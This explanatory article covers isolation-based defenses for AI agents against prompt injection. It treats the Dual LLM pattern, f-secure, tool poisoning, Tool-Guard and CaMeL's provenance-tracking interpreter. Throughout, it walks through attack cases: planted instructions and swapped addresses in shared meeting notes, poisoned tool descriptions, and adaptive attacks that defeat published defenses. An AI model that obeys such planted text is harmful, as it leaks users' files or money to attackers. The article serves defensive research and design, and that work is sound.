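# Architectural isolation inside AI agents: capabilities and the separation of planning from execution

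## How an agent's authority can be turned against its user

Architectural isolation means building an AI agent from parts that hold different permissions, so that text from an untrusted source cannot control what the agent does. An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it call outside functions, or tools, and read their results until it finishes a task. The tools may read files, search the web, send email or move money, and they usually run with the user's permissions. Attackers exploit those permissions through prompt injection, in which they plant text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats it as an instruction. Isolation limits what the agent can do when the model follows planted text, but it does not help the model spot that text.

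Most of the designs borrow from the operating-system security of the 1960s and 1970s. The best known, CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, even takes part of its vocabulary from that work. The borrowing makes sense because agents have an old security problem, in which a program with broad permissions acts on input from someone who lacks them. The new difficulty is that agents take instructions in ordinary language, which has no marker to distinguish an instruction from a report of one.

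### The loop and the meeting notes

An ordinary agent works in a cycle. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), describes this cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, repeated until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The model works from a single text, its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own intermediate reasoning and whatever the tools return. The model uses this text to write its next tool call, and the surrounding software runs it.

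Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested. Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes from last week's meeting, which are stored in a shared file. The agent's first tool call opens the notes and adds their text to the model's context. The model finds the name and address there, then makes one call to fetch the document and another to send the email. This is an ordinary task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for agents under attack, includes a similar one, in which the user wants to invite Dora to a Slack workspace and tells the agent to find her address on her website.

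An attacker who can edit the notes could add a line telling the agent to forward some of the user's other files as well. If the model complies, the attacker has changed the task's control flow, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with another one, without writing any instruction. The agent then makes exactly the calls the user wanted, in the right order, but sends the document to a stranger. This attack changes only the data flow, which is the path by which values move from sources into the arguments of actions. The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the name of the document, so that Bob receives the payroll file.

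A false address is not strictly prompt injection, because it is not presented as a command. It does the same harm, though, and a defense that stops only planted commands will not stop it, because even a model that followed its user perfectly would send the email to that address.

Both attacks are easy because the agent plans, interprets data and triggers actions in a single context. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures by the boundary where separation first breaks down. Between agent and tools, the basic failure is that the agent treats returned content as trusted instructions. Between agent and execution, the basic failure is that the software treats the model's output as ready to run, without any step that could check, delay or block it. The planted line in Bob's notes exploits the first failure and then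 the second.

Security researchers distinguish direct injection, which arrives in the user's turn, from indirect injection, which arrives in content the agent reads while working. Bob's notes are an example of indirect injection, which is more serious for agents with tools because the user may never see the text. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) recounts the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which allowed an attacker to extract data without any interaction from the user.

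### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a very similar problem. A website would ask for a visitor's name and paste the answer into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who typed the right characters could make the database treat part of the "name" as another command. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries. The program sends the command with a blank for the name, and the database sets the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the blank, so the text can only be treated as a value.

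*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In each, an attacker's data gets into a channel that also carries control information. Telephone networks had a similar flaw even earlier, because control tones travelled on the voice channel, where callers could forge them, until the industry moved the signaling elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues conclude from the cases that engineers did cure that "detection lost and structure won"; SQL injection, for example, was not cured by getting better at recognizing malicious names.

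The same fix is not available inside a language model. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell exactly where a command ends and a value begins, but English has no grammar that marks this boundary, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. A developer can wrap untrusted text in delimiters and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model respects the delimiters only through a learned tendency, which an attacker can work against. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which current models did not usably separate instructions from data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably made them do so. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to enforce any firm boundary.

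A parameterized SQL query protects the structure of the command but doesn't check whether the values are true, so a visitor who types a false name still gets it into the database. Likewise, an agent that fixes the three calls of the Bob task in advance would still send the document to whatever address the notes contain, unless it had additional mechanisms to protect the data flow.

### Older ideas about authority

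Norm Hardy gave the classic account of the problem in 1988. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, only because it had to store its statistics in that directory. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

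An agent fits the description well because it can send mail from the user's account, which whoever edited the meeting notes cannot do. Dehghantanha lists this among attackers' goals as privilege escalation, which means using the agent's privileges for actions the attacker could not perform directly.

The compiler was vulnerable because it relied on ambient authority, meaning permissions that come with the account a program runs under and that it can use for any purpose. It could not use the user's authority to open one file and its own to open another. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had already described an alternative in 1966, in which programs hold capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to perform specific actions on it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the output file, but could not give it a token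 for the billing file without having one. Because each token combines a file's name with the permission to use it, the compiler would not apply its own permissions to a file the user had named.

James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force added the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy before it takes effect. Anderson required that the monitor be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough to verify. In an agent, it naturally belongs between the model and the tools. Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's requirements as a checklist for newer systems. For instance, a leak through a side channel bypasses the monitor, and a policy that a language model wrote is hard to verify.

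Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) argued that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs, which they called the principle of least privilege. The Bob task needs permission to read one file of notes and one document, and to send one message. An agent with ambient authority typically has access to the whole mailbox and drive. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule allows it.

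These ideas concern who may act, whereas Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, concerns what an actor has read. It ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. In the version that matters most for agents, a program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its level. An ordinary agent that reads the notes, which an outsider can edit, therefore drops to their level and may no longer send email. This stops the attack but also prevents the user's task, because no message can go to Bob unless the notes are read. One solution is endorsement, in which a trusted party raises the value's level again, perhaps by confirming the address. Another is to divide the agent so that one part reads the notes and a different part plans the actions.

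Information-flow control labels each value instead of the whole program, and anything computed from several values inherits the restrictions of all of them. If one file is open to the user, Bob and Carol, and another only to the user and Bob, then a summary of both may go only to the user and Bob. The classic difficulty is the implicit flow. Suppose a program sends a harmless message if a secret has one value and sends nothing if it has another. Anyone who can see whether the message arrives learns something about the secret, even though the message contains no part of it.

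The word "capability" is used for two of these things. For Dennis and Van Horn, it is a permission that a program must hold to act. In CaMeL, it is a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it. The software checks this tag when the value is about to enter a tool call, but the tag itself grants no permission. In the Bob task, a capability in the older sense might be the right to send one message to one address, while a CaMeL capability would be the record that this address came from the meeting notes. The terms *capability token* for the permission and *provenance label* for the tag distinguish the two.

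### What the attacker can and cannot do

A security claim means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker controls. Narisetty and colleagues set out the threat model now standard for this kind of defense. The defense must protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. The developer's instructions and the user's typed request count as trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defenses work, and can try repeatedly, adjusting each attempt based on the last. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the policy.

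Trust in the user's request is probably the weakest of these assumptions. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, pointed out that somebody can trick a user into pasting untrusted text into the conversation. The system then labels that text as trusted, and every later check relies on the wrong label.

The model also leaves out some attackers. Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes, including insiders and people who tamper with the components an agent relies on. A malicious plugin runs with the agent's privileges once someone installs it, and separating planning from reading does little about that. Isolation designs mainly target the class Dehghantanha calls the malicious content provider, who need not be a user of the system. They also focus on preventing unauthorized actions. An attacker who only gets a false sentence into a summary harms the user but doesn't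 make the agent do anything it lacked permission to do.

### Measuring attacks

Most figures in this field come from AgentDojo. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces: an office with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The four workplaces also have a total of 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal from the same workplace, which gives 240 cases for the office (40 tasks and 6 goals) and 629 across all four. A later study, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), reports over 900 pairings.

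The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly put it, in the body of an email or inside a file. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated workplace, for example whether the money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too.

Two quantities matter. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of runs in which it completes the user's task, and researchers report it both without attacks and under attack, where a run counts only if the agent also causes none of the attacker's side effects. Neither figure means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests the more capable models were often easier to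 attack, in part because weak models bungled the attacker's task along with the user's. (Those models solved less than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked them, a figure of historical interest only.)

The Bob example shows a gap in the benchmark. Each attacker goal is written as an instruction for the agent to carry out, so the attack success rate largely misses cases such as a page that gives the wrong address for Dora but contains no instruction.

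### Why training and filtering give no guarantee

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to catch those instructions before the model reads them. Both defenses reduce the number of successful attacks, but for years researchers tested them mostly on fixed collections of known attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The team came largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have good reason to want such defenses to work. The attackers, some automated and some human, proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the text. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

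| Approach | Defense | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
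| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The gap between fixed and automated attacks is widest on AgentDojo. The benchmark's stock attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Another defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The automated attack used no information about how MELON works, yet it got past the defense in 76% of cases because it produced, by chance, texts that took effect only in the real run.

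Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with over 500 participants. They compared the entrants with the automated search on a subset of scenarios, where the search succeeded 69% of the time and the entrants collectively succeeded every time. A defense that withstands the automated search may therefore still fail against human attackers.

The rows of the table do not rank the defenses against one another, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's own test procedure. RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model, so their results have no direct bearing on Bob's notes. The attackers also had a great deal of computing power and, against the filters, could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider editing a shared file normally could not. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters take few resources to deploy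 and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the study shows that a low score on known attacks does not establish safety against a determined attacker. All twelve defenses leave the decision to a model, either the agent's own or a second one. There has been much less testing of whether designs that take the decision away from the model hold up under the same treatment.

Models have since become more resistant to injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol, as Cross reports them, are 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. By those figures, about one indirect attack in 35 still succeeds, and Bob's notes arrive through the indirect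 channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same imbalance between direct and indirect injection in the preceding generation.

A success rate of one in 35 might be tolerable if attackers tried only once, but they can retry. Published figures for repeated attempts come from somewhat older models. Narisetty and colleagues report that Gray Swan's adaptive attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, but it had not levelled off by a hundred attempts.

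Results also depend heavily on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no additional safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

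## Separating the planning model from untrusted text

No training method or filter guarantees that a model will ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. A designer can instead assume that any model reading untrusted text may obey such instructions, and prevent that model from taking dangerous actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a design based on this assumption, and several later systems build on it.

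The design has three parts. The privileged model receives the user's request, selects actions and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison expects that this model could "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that exchanges messages with the user, starts the two models and runs the tools.

A model that processes text containing an attack can repeat the attack in its output, so the controller never passes that output to the privileged model. It stores each result under a name, such as `$VAR1`, and reports only that the name now holds a result. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then sends the controller a request to summarize `$VAR1` with the quarantined model. The controller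 replaces the name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model sends a request to display `$VAR2` to the user.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the output is exactly one of those categories and pass it on. The quarantined model may pick the wrong category, but its output cannot contain an instruction.

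### Bob's document under the Dual LLM pattern

For the request to send Bob his document, the privileged model can write the whole plan from the user's words alone.

| Step | Carried out by | Stored as | What altered notes can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | search tool | `$NOTES` | the text of the notes |
| Extract the document's name | quarantined model | `$NAME` | the name |
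| Extract Bob's address | quarantined model | `$ADDRESS` | the address |
| Fetch the document called `$NAME` | drive tool | `$DOC` | which document the tool fetches |
| Email `$DOC` to `$ADDRESS` | mail tool | nothing | what Bob's email contains and who gets it |

A planted line telling the agent to forward the user's other files now reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. If that model follows the instruction, it can only write something wrong into `$NAME` or `$ADDRESS`. The privileged model reads neither, so the notes cannot add a sixth step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) builds the same limit into a formal model of agents with machine-checked proofs, where an injection under this pattern can only corrupt an answer.

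In Bob's case, an attacker can redirect the document by corrupting the answer, either by planting an instruction to return a different address or by replacing the address in the notes. The controller then puts the attacker's address into the last call, and the document goes to a stranger even though the plan is correct. The 2025 CaMeL paper used this example to show that the pattern does not protect the data flow. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism and said the flaw was new to him. CaMeL's provenance labels are meant to fix it.

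In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) call the version of the attack that contains no instruction *data injection*. They compare it to attacks on conventional software in which the attacker supplies no code, only data that makes the existing code misbehave.

Corrupted answers can also disclose private information. Suppose the plan gives the quarantined model an outsider's email together with the user's private notes, asks for a draft reply and sends the draft. The plan never called for disclosing the notes, but the draft can contain anything the quarantined model was given. Dongol assumes the attacker can choose how the answer depends on everything in the query. He counts a disclosure as a leak only if the same plan would not have made it with a model that never obeys untrusted text. By that standard, an assistant whose user told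 it to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is not leaking the calendar when it does so.

Even a summary shown only to the user carries some risk. A link or an image address can encode private data, and displaying the image sends that data to the attacker's server. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites. He had no firm remedy for a summary that leads the user to copy data to an outside site, and called his own proposal "pretty bad". He worried most about complexity, because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the whole design.

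### One model in two contexts

The protection comes from limiting what each model call can read and do, so it doesn't require two different models, as the name suggests. The same model can plan in one context and read email in another, provided the software keeps the contexts apart and gives tools only to the first. The user can still see a single agent with one role.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows this with a small programming language for agents. Its `fork` command saves the current conversation, runs a side task and then restores the saved version, while `clear` empties the conversation. A program can fork, clear, show the model an untrusted email and keep only the answer, labelled as untrusted. The planning conversation then continues without the email in it. In this account, isolation is a policy the programmer writes, and the architecture need not impose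 it. Kim and colleagues likewise divide a single agent into a trusted and an untrusted part with different privileges, and give the trusted part identifiers in place of untrusted data.

Using two models has practical advantages. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small and cheap, and may run on the user's machine. In that case, the company hosting the planning model never sees the user's files.

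Using two models does not give the same protection if their contexts are not separate. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a defense it calls dual-LLM, in which the quarantined model summarizes every tool result and the privileged model reads the summary. The defense instructs the quarantined model to leave out anything that looks like a directive, but the model must follow that instruction while reading the attack. Willison's rule against passing on free text is meant to avoid relying on the quarantined model to do this.

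Google's security design for Gemini in Chrome was partly inspired by the Dual LLM pattern. A separate critic model checks the planning model's actions, but the planning model still reads web pages, which Google says makes it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. A test result for a "dual-LLM" defense therefore means little without knowing whether the planner could read the quarantined model's text.

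### Six patterns and what they cost

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the Dual LLM pattern, that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
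|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developer did not foresee | Nothing through the results; a hostile request can still pick a wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Choosing a step in light of an earlier result | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
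| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split into independent pieces | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted results only by name | Planning based on what the text says | Corrupt the quarantined model's answers |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps that the program did not provide for | Corrupt values inside the program |
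| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of the user's wording | Influence the query made before the deletion |

Unlike the others, the last pattern guards against hostile text in the user's own request, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

How much a pattern limits an agent depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, and they expect an email and calendar assistant to lose very little usefulness, because an incoming message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A database assistant loses more, because a model that may not read the results of its queries cannot tell whether they answered the user's question, or try again if they did not. A coding agent loses the most in their examples. In the safest version, a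 quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name, and the agent never sees the explanations or examples that a human programmer would read first.

Even that limit may be too generous. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper, Willison (2025) suspects that an inventive attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a 30-character name. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain one. Nobody has established how long an answer must be to steer a planner, and the threshold presumably differs from model to model.

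The email assistant also shows that a fixed plan may permit more than it seems to. If a user asks it to reply to a message with whatever information the sender wants, the plan is to read the message, search the mailbox, then write and send a reply. An attacker who wrote the message can influence the search and the content of the reply without departing from the plan. Similarly, a file assistant that commits in advance to searching for and moving files has already allowed the two operations an attacker would need to put private files in a public folder.

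Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while today's kind of language model runs the agents and the defenses alike. They expect better models and detectors to help but not to change this, citing image recognition, where researchers have worked for over a decade on inputs designed to fool a classifier without solving the problem. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining patterns.

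Their argument is about guarantees, not rates, so it isn't answered by the fact that models have become much harder to inject since they made it in June 2025. A more serious objection is that their own catalogue includes code-then-execute, the pattern CaMeL uses, and an agent that can write a program over all its tools is fairly general. Such an agent still cannot do a data-dependent task, in which the content it reads decides what must be done next, such as a request to carry out whatever tasks are listed in an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the planner cannot know the steps without seeing the untrusted text, and seeing that text would break the isolation. Writing the plan one line at a time does not help if the planner still sees only variable names. The argument is therefore stronger against agents that may change course because of anything they read than against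 planners that learn only a few limited facts from untrusted data.

### f-secure and the planner that reads only trusted data

Security does not require hiding every tool result from the planner, since some results come from sources the user trusts. The f-secure system, presented by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguishes trusted results from untrusted ones. Its planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format, naming the tool or model to run and its input. A rule-based executor runs the step, starting a new model instance if the step involves reading text. The result goes into temporary storage, and the plan receives only a reference such as `{Data_output:1}`.

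When the planner prepares the next step, a security monitor decides which stored results the planner may open. Each item is labeled trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from a mix of trusted and untrusted items counts as untrusted. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to read the emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two messages from coworkers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner the coworkers' messages and withholds the attacker's, so the planner can see that a notification is due. Willison's design would treat the whole search result as untrusted, so the planner would need a yes or no from a quarantined model that had read all three messages.

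Wu and colleagues prove a property they call *execution trace non-compromise*. Take two collections of information, Q₁ and Q₂, that contain the same trusted items but may differ in any way in their untrusted ones. For every user request q and every sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

Changing the untrusted data therefore does not make any sequence of steps more or less likely. The property is defined in terms of probabilities because a language model may plan the same request differently on different runs. The proof makes no assumption about how well the model resists attacks, so it also applies to newer models. It does assume the labels are correct. If the user marks the shared meeting notes as trusted, the planner will read whatever an outsider has added to them.

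On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks planted in tool results, f-secure had an attack success rate of zero with all four models tested. Without it, the same models, all from 2024 or earlier, had rates between 1.1% and 67.4%. The theorem predicts the zero rate because every attack in that benchmark needs the agent to make a call the user did not ask for. The result does not measure protection against false addresses, and in f-secure, as in the Dual LLM pattern, a reference can stand for the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Wu and colleagues also leave out attacks on the model that processes the text, so instructions in a web page can still stop that model from summarizing it.

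### Poisoned tool descriptions

A planner learns which tools are available from descriptions written by the tools' developers. Many agents now find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets outside servers offer tools and their descriptions. A malicious or compromised server can put instructions in a description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this attack, credits the company Invariant Labs with naming it *tool poisoning*. Quarantining tool results doesn't stop the attack, because the poisoned text reaches the planner before any tool runs.

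The guarantees described so far do not cover attacks through tool descriptions. Wu and colleagues label tool descriptions as trusted, Kim and colleagues assume that the user or developer supplied the list of tools, and Dongol puts tool poisoning outside the scope of his proofs. Results for ordinary injection do not carry over either. In the *MCPTox* tests, attacks written for tool results worked far less often when moved into descriptions, so a low success rate for these attacks may only mean that they were badly adapted. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) uses 32 attacks written for descriptions and counts an attack as successful only if it leaves evidence in the test environment, such as a new file or a server log entry.

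In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, which runs each app in isolation but lets the planner read all the apps' descriptions. They installed two taxi-fare apps and put an instruction in one app's description telling the planner to leave out the other. The user then saw only the malicious app's fare, without learning that the other app had been available.

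ACE writes the plan before the planner has seen any installed app. The planner uses only the user's request to invent the apps it needs, such as a document loader and a text summarizer, and writes a program that uses them. A second stage matches each imagined app with installed ones, judging one pair at a time so that one app's description cannot affect whether another qualifies. A misleading description can still get an app selected, but it cannot add steps to the program.

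ACE blocked all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks, but these are placed in tool results, not tool descriptions. Li and colleagues tested ACE against poisoned descriptions using only their own attack. In its best configuration, ACE completed 75.2% of the benchmark's tasks. Most failures occurred because the system did not match the hypothetical app in its plan to the right installed app, which happened in about 18% of tasks. Newer models would probably do better at this, but a planner without information about the available tools will sometimes plan for one the user does not have. ACE also handles only single requests, not continuing conversations.

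In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the attack in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. In their example, the altered description of a backup tool leads the planner to email account details to an outsider before making a bank transfer. The email and transfer tools are both genuine. Shi and colleagues altered about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones the agent rarely used, and tested five existing defenses. The attack success rate stayed relatively high with all five, and the agents still completed most of the users' tasks, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

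Their reply, Tool-Guard, uses what they call *isolated planning*. It keeps the tools in two lists and prompts the planner for a next step once for each list, showing it only that list's descriptions. All tools start in the same list. Before a call runs, Tool-Guard checks whether it fits the user's request and the steps already approved, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to the second list and plans again. The moved tool is usually not malicious itself. In the bank example, it would be the email tool, which the planner could then consider without seeing the backup tool's description.

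Across five runs with each of three models, Tool-Guard kept the average attack success rate between 0.4% and 1.5%. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the defense. The most effective one succeeded 15.5% of the time without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it, but they ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, which was already one of the models least susceptible to the attack. An agent with Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long.

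When Shi and colleagues removed the two lists and kept only the checks, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 72% to 56%. The separation therefore mainly keeps the agent useful, while the checks provide the security. A language model makes these checks without access to the tool descriptions, so they are harder to manipulate through those descriptions, but they provide no guarantee of the kind Wu and colleagues prove. They also don't protect Bob's document, because the second check accepts any address that appears in an earlier tool result, including one an attacker wrote into the meeting notes.

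## Running the plan in an interpreter that tracks where data came from

To protect Bob's document, the system must record where his address came from and check that record against a rule before sending the email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which does both. CaMeL keeps the two models of the Dual LLM pattern but replaces the controller with an interpreter that labels every value in the plan and checks the labels before each tool call.

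### From a request to a program

The planning model writes the whole plan as a program, using only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python for these programs. Willison explains that it is based on Python because language models already write Python well. It excludes open-ended `while` loops, for example, which would make a plan harder to follow.

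The interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and evaluates it one node at a time. A node might be a tool call, an assignment or a condition. This lets the interpreter attach a label to every value the program computes, which standard Python would not do.

Tools appear in the program as functions. So does the quarantined model, which takes a question, some text and the type of answer expected, such as an email address. Because the planning model never sees what a function returns, it has to know the form of the result in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions did not include this information, so CaMeL's designers had to add it, according to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

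Each label lists a value's sources and its permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event, which might be readable only by the user and the invitees. Its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. As usual in information-flow control, a computed value carries the combined labels of its inputs.

A policy is an ordinary Python function. It receives the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. For example, one of CaMeL's policies for the AgentDojo bank allows a password change only if the new password came from the user.

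### Following Bob's address to the send call

A simplified program for the Bob task might look like this. The comments show the labels that the interpreter attaches. The planning model neither writes these labels nor receives them as input.

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
# sources: meeting notes          readers: user, Bob, Carol

name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes, Text)
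# sources: meeting notes          readers: user, Bob, Carol

address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, Email)
# sources: meeting notes          readers: user, Bob, Carol

doc = fetch_document(name)
# sources: meeting notes, drive   readers: user, Bob

send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
# policy: does the user trust this address?
#         may its owner read the attachment?
```

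The quarantined model reads the notes, so its answer inherits their label regardless of its content. An instruction planted in the notes can change the address but cannot remove the label. When the interpreter reaches `send_email`, it passes the address, the document and both labels to the policy.

If the user had typed the address into the request, the label would name the user as its source and the policy could accept it. Here the label names the meeting notes, which outsiders can edit, so the policy compares the address with those the user already trusts. If Bob's usual address is among them, the email goes out without interruption. If the address is unknown, the interpreter asks the user to approve the message. An attacker's address would lead to this question, but so would Bob's real address if he had just changed it, because the label records where the address came from and not whether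 it is correct. (Users who see such questions too often may approve them without reading.)

The list of readers guards against two attacks that a check on the recipient's address would miss. An attacker who changes the document's name in the notes can make the program fetch the payroll file, but the policy stops the email because Bob is not allowed to read that file. An attacker who replaces Bob's address with Carol's gets past the address check if the user trusts Carol, but the policy stops this email too because she is not allowed to read Bob's document. If she were, the email would go to her by mistake, but she would learn nothing she could not already have looked up.

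This protection depends on having policies. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out, CaMeL without policies still separates the two models but does not check the data flow. Bob's document is then as exposed as it was under the Dual LLM pattern.

### What a fixed program leaves open

Even without policies, CaMeL provides what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the program runs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if a plan pays an invoice when an email confirms that the goods have arrived, whoever writes the email can trigger the payment but cannot add a call that the program does not contain.

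How much protection this gives depends on the program. Garby and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to one of the tools. Whoever controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, even though every call was already in the program. The attack succeeded with policy checks turned off. Control-flow integrity formally held, but it gave very little protection because the program was so general.

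### Results with policies on and off

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Garby and colleagues report that two attacks met the benchmark's criterion for success. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had altered the document. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching test wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

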